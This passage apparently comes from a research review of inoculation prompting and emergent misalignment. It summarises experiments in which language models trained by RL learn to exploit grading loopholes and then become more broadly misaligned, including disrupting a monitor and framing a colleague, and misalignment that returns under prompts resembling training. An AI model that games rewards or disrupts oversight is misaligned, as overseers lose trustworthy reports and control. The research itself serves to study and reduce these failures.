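A developer can add an inoculation prompt only to training that it controls. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether a model could learn in advance that cheating is acceptable and retain this during later training. They generated about 56,000 documents, totalling roughly 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One is a fictional magazine article from 2035 about how AI developers came to value systems that find loopholes. They mixed the documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, trained Llama on the mixture, and then ran the same RL, with four runs per condition.

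The documents made the model describe cheating more favourably, both in answer to direct questions and in related tasks. It kept to this view more often than the original model did when told that its training had been false, when asked to criticize its own answer, and when another model argued against it. It also rated actual examples of cheating from the RL runs more favourably.

Yet the models trained on documents became more misaligned after learning to cheat. Their scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, while those of the cheating models without documents or an inoculation prompt ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest together. This gives p = 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest value this test can produce with so few runs.

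Part of the gap existed before RL. The documents alone raised the rate of disrupting the monitor from about 0% to about 90%, for reasons that Jose and Stastny can't fully explain. Reducing the documents to 10% or 1% of the mixture didn't help. Leaving out this scenario gives a fairer estimate of what cheating added.

| Misalignment without the monitor scenario | Before RL | After learning to cheat | Rise |
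|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Training on the version with closed loopholes raised the document model's score only to 0.334, so cheating accounts for most of the increase. Document models learned to cheat sooner, but the extra practice probably doesn't explain their higher scores. Both kinds of model eventually cheated almost every time, and a model learns almost nothing from a GRPO group in which every answer earns the same reward.

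The documents may have presented a different behaviour as acceptable from the one the models showed in the RL runs. The magazine article describes good systems as finding loopholes and reporting them so that developers can fix them, and it treats silent exploitation as the danger. The models in the RL runs exploited the loopholes without reporting them, so a model that believed the article could still regard its own cheating as bad. However, the document model rated examples of such cheating more favourably, so its approval apparently extended to them. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that documents about the specific tricks might work better.

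### Adding an association and overriding one

Jose and Stastny propose that 200 million tokens of documents can add an association but are too few to override an existing one. Llama presumably learned from far more text in pretraining that cheating goes with other bad behaviour. The documents changed its stated opinion without removing that link. They may even have strengthened the link, since a text arguing that cheating is no longer a sign of misalignment has to mention the two together.

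To check that documents can influence later spillover at all, they generated about 19,000 more, claiming that AI systems that cheat also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Llama had no strong link between the two traits. Training it only on the documents or only to cheat barely changed how often it gave consequentialist reasons in moral dilemmas. Training it on the documents and then to cheat made it give such reasons much more often.

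This is some of the clearest evidence for the associative account. The researchers chose the association before the RL, and the spillover matched it even though the reward had nothing to do with ethics. A persona theorist could still say that the documents described a character, the consequentialist cheat, and that the model took on this character when it began to cheat.

The contrast between adding and overriding is less certain because the successful documents described what cheating systems are like, while the unsuccessful ones described cheating as useful. A closer comparison would use documents claiming that systems that cheat are otherwise honest and kind. If those failed too, the strength of the existing association would be a more convincing explanation. The experiments also used only one model and one set of coding problems.

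Second-hand accounts of MacDiarmid and colleagues' work disagree. In one, documents broke the link between cheating and misalignment in Anthropic's model. Dubiński and colleagues instead credit inoculation prompts, which they say reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%. Their account fits the results with Llama much better.

In the model trained on the documents, the prompt that called cheating helpful and aligned kept misalignment down, but the prompt about the grading script worked unreliably. A statement in the prompt can evidently limit misalignment even when the same general message, learned earlier from documents, does not.

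### A replication without a clear benefit

In UK AISI's replication of the Anthropic experiment, Golechha and colleagues trained six versions of Olmo-7B, each with a different ending to the system prompt. Two endings permitted or requested cheating, two discouraged it, one was neutral and one was blank. All six models learned to cheat, and those encouraged to do so learned fastest. Models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing a colleague. Jose and Stastny describe this as no measurable benefit from inoculation.

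This could easily be due to chance, because each ending had only one run and Olmo-7B's results had varied widely between otherwise identical runs. There was also little misalignment to prevent, since Olmo-7B had scored low in the main prompted experiment with the same KL penalty.

The model may also lack the association between cheating and immorality that inoculation is supposed to interrupt, as Golechha and colleagues suspect of open models. If so, the associative account would predict no benefit from inoculation. But this explanation is too convenient to accept unless researchers measure the association first. They could ask several models whether cheating is immoral and what else a cheating assistant would do, then check whether inoculation helps most in the models with the strongest association.

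The KL penalty is another possible reason. If it led the model to cheat from memory, without reasoning about it, how the prompt presents cheating might have less influence on what the model learns about itself. A better test would be several runs of Olmo-32B without the penalty, half with permission to cheat and half without, since that model showed more misalignment after cheating.

### Misalignment that returns in the right context

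A model can pass ordinary tests after inoculation and still misbehave when the prompt resembles its training. Dubiński and colleagues found this even in the comparison that first suggested that permission matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, with a note about legitimate purposes, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without this framing, so the framing alone didn't cause the increase. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect, at 0.3%.

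They also trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the evil-assistant instruction. These models became misaligned under several harmless-looking system prompts, including one that described a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not. One possible reason is that every example of insecure code came with a system prompt, so any later system prompt resembled the training. But this can't fully explain inoculation, because the placebo in Tan and colleagues' experiment was also a system prompt, and it failed to prevent misalignment when the model was tested without it.

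In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. With the training instruction, they nearly always did. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so the models apparently responded to words from the training prompt as well as to what the instruction meant.

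These results complicate the associative account. If permission had changed what insecure code implies about the assistant, there should have been no broad misalignment to elicit. Instead, training seems to have tied some of that misalignment to a context. This fits the weak persona account, in which the conversation affects which character appears. Low misalignment scores on ordinary questions therefore don't show that inoculation has fully prevented spillover.

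The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by having GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuning it on them. With the same prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect.

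Training on written reasoning also seems to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on another model's wrong answers without reasoning. It was 6.3% when that model produced the examples with its reasoning switched on but the researchers deleted the reasoning, and 3.1% when they left it in. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the written reasoning, perhaps the format or the answers themselves.

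### Engineering the links directly

Changing the prompt gives the behaviour a different meaning during training. A more direct approach is to change the model beforehand so that one trait no longer brings on another. In a preliminary experiment posted on a research forum in July 2026, an independent researcher tried to create and to remove such links between traits.

To link harmful financial advice to owls, the researcher first trained a removable set of LoRA parameters, called an adapter, that made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give such advice. The researcher then froze the adapter and trained the underlying model to express a love of owls with the adapter attached, and on ordinary answers with it detached. Without the adapter, the model behaved normally. But when the researcher trained it on harmful financial advice again, it named the owl as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. Training on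 two other harmful datasets produced the same preference 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, which suggests that the link involved something the three datasets share.

Removing links used a similar method. The researcher attached an adapter trained on bad medical advice, then trained the model underneath to answer general questions as the original model would. Five rounds of this, each with a fresh adapter, reduced the broad misalignment caused by new training on bad advice.

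| New training data | Broad misalignment before and after | Bad advice within the subject before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% and 11% | 56% and 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% and 26% | 90.3% and 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% and 8.9% | 89.5% and 90.8% |

The financial and sports results are more informative because the models learned the bad advice as thoroughly as before, so weaker learning of the target trait can't explain their lower broad misalignment. The removal training also hadn't used either subject. This suggests that the narrow behaviour can be separated from its spillover, and that training aimed at the link between them may succeed where documents about cheating failed.

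The researcher tested removal on only one small model and didn't check for side effects on other aspects of alignment. The remaining misalignment could also depend on context, as it did after inoculation. Testing the treated models with prompts that resemble the bad advice would show whether the method had removed the link or only confined it to such prompts.
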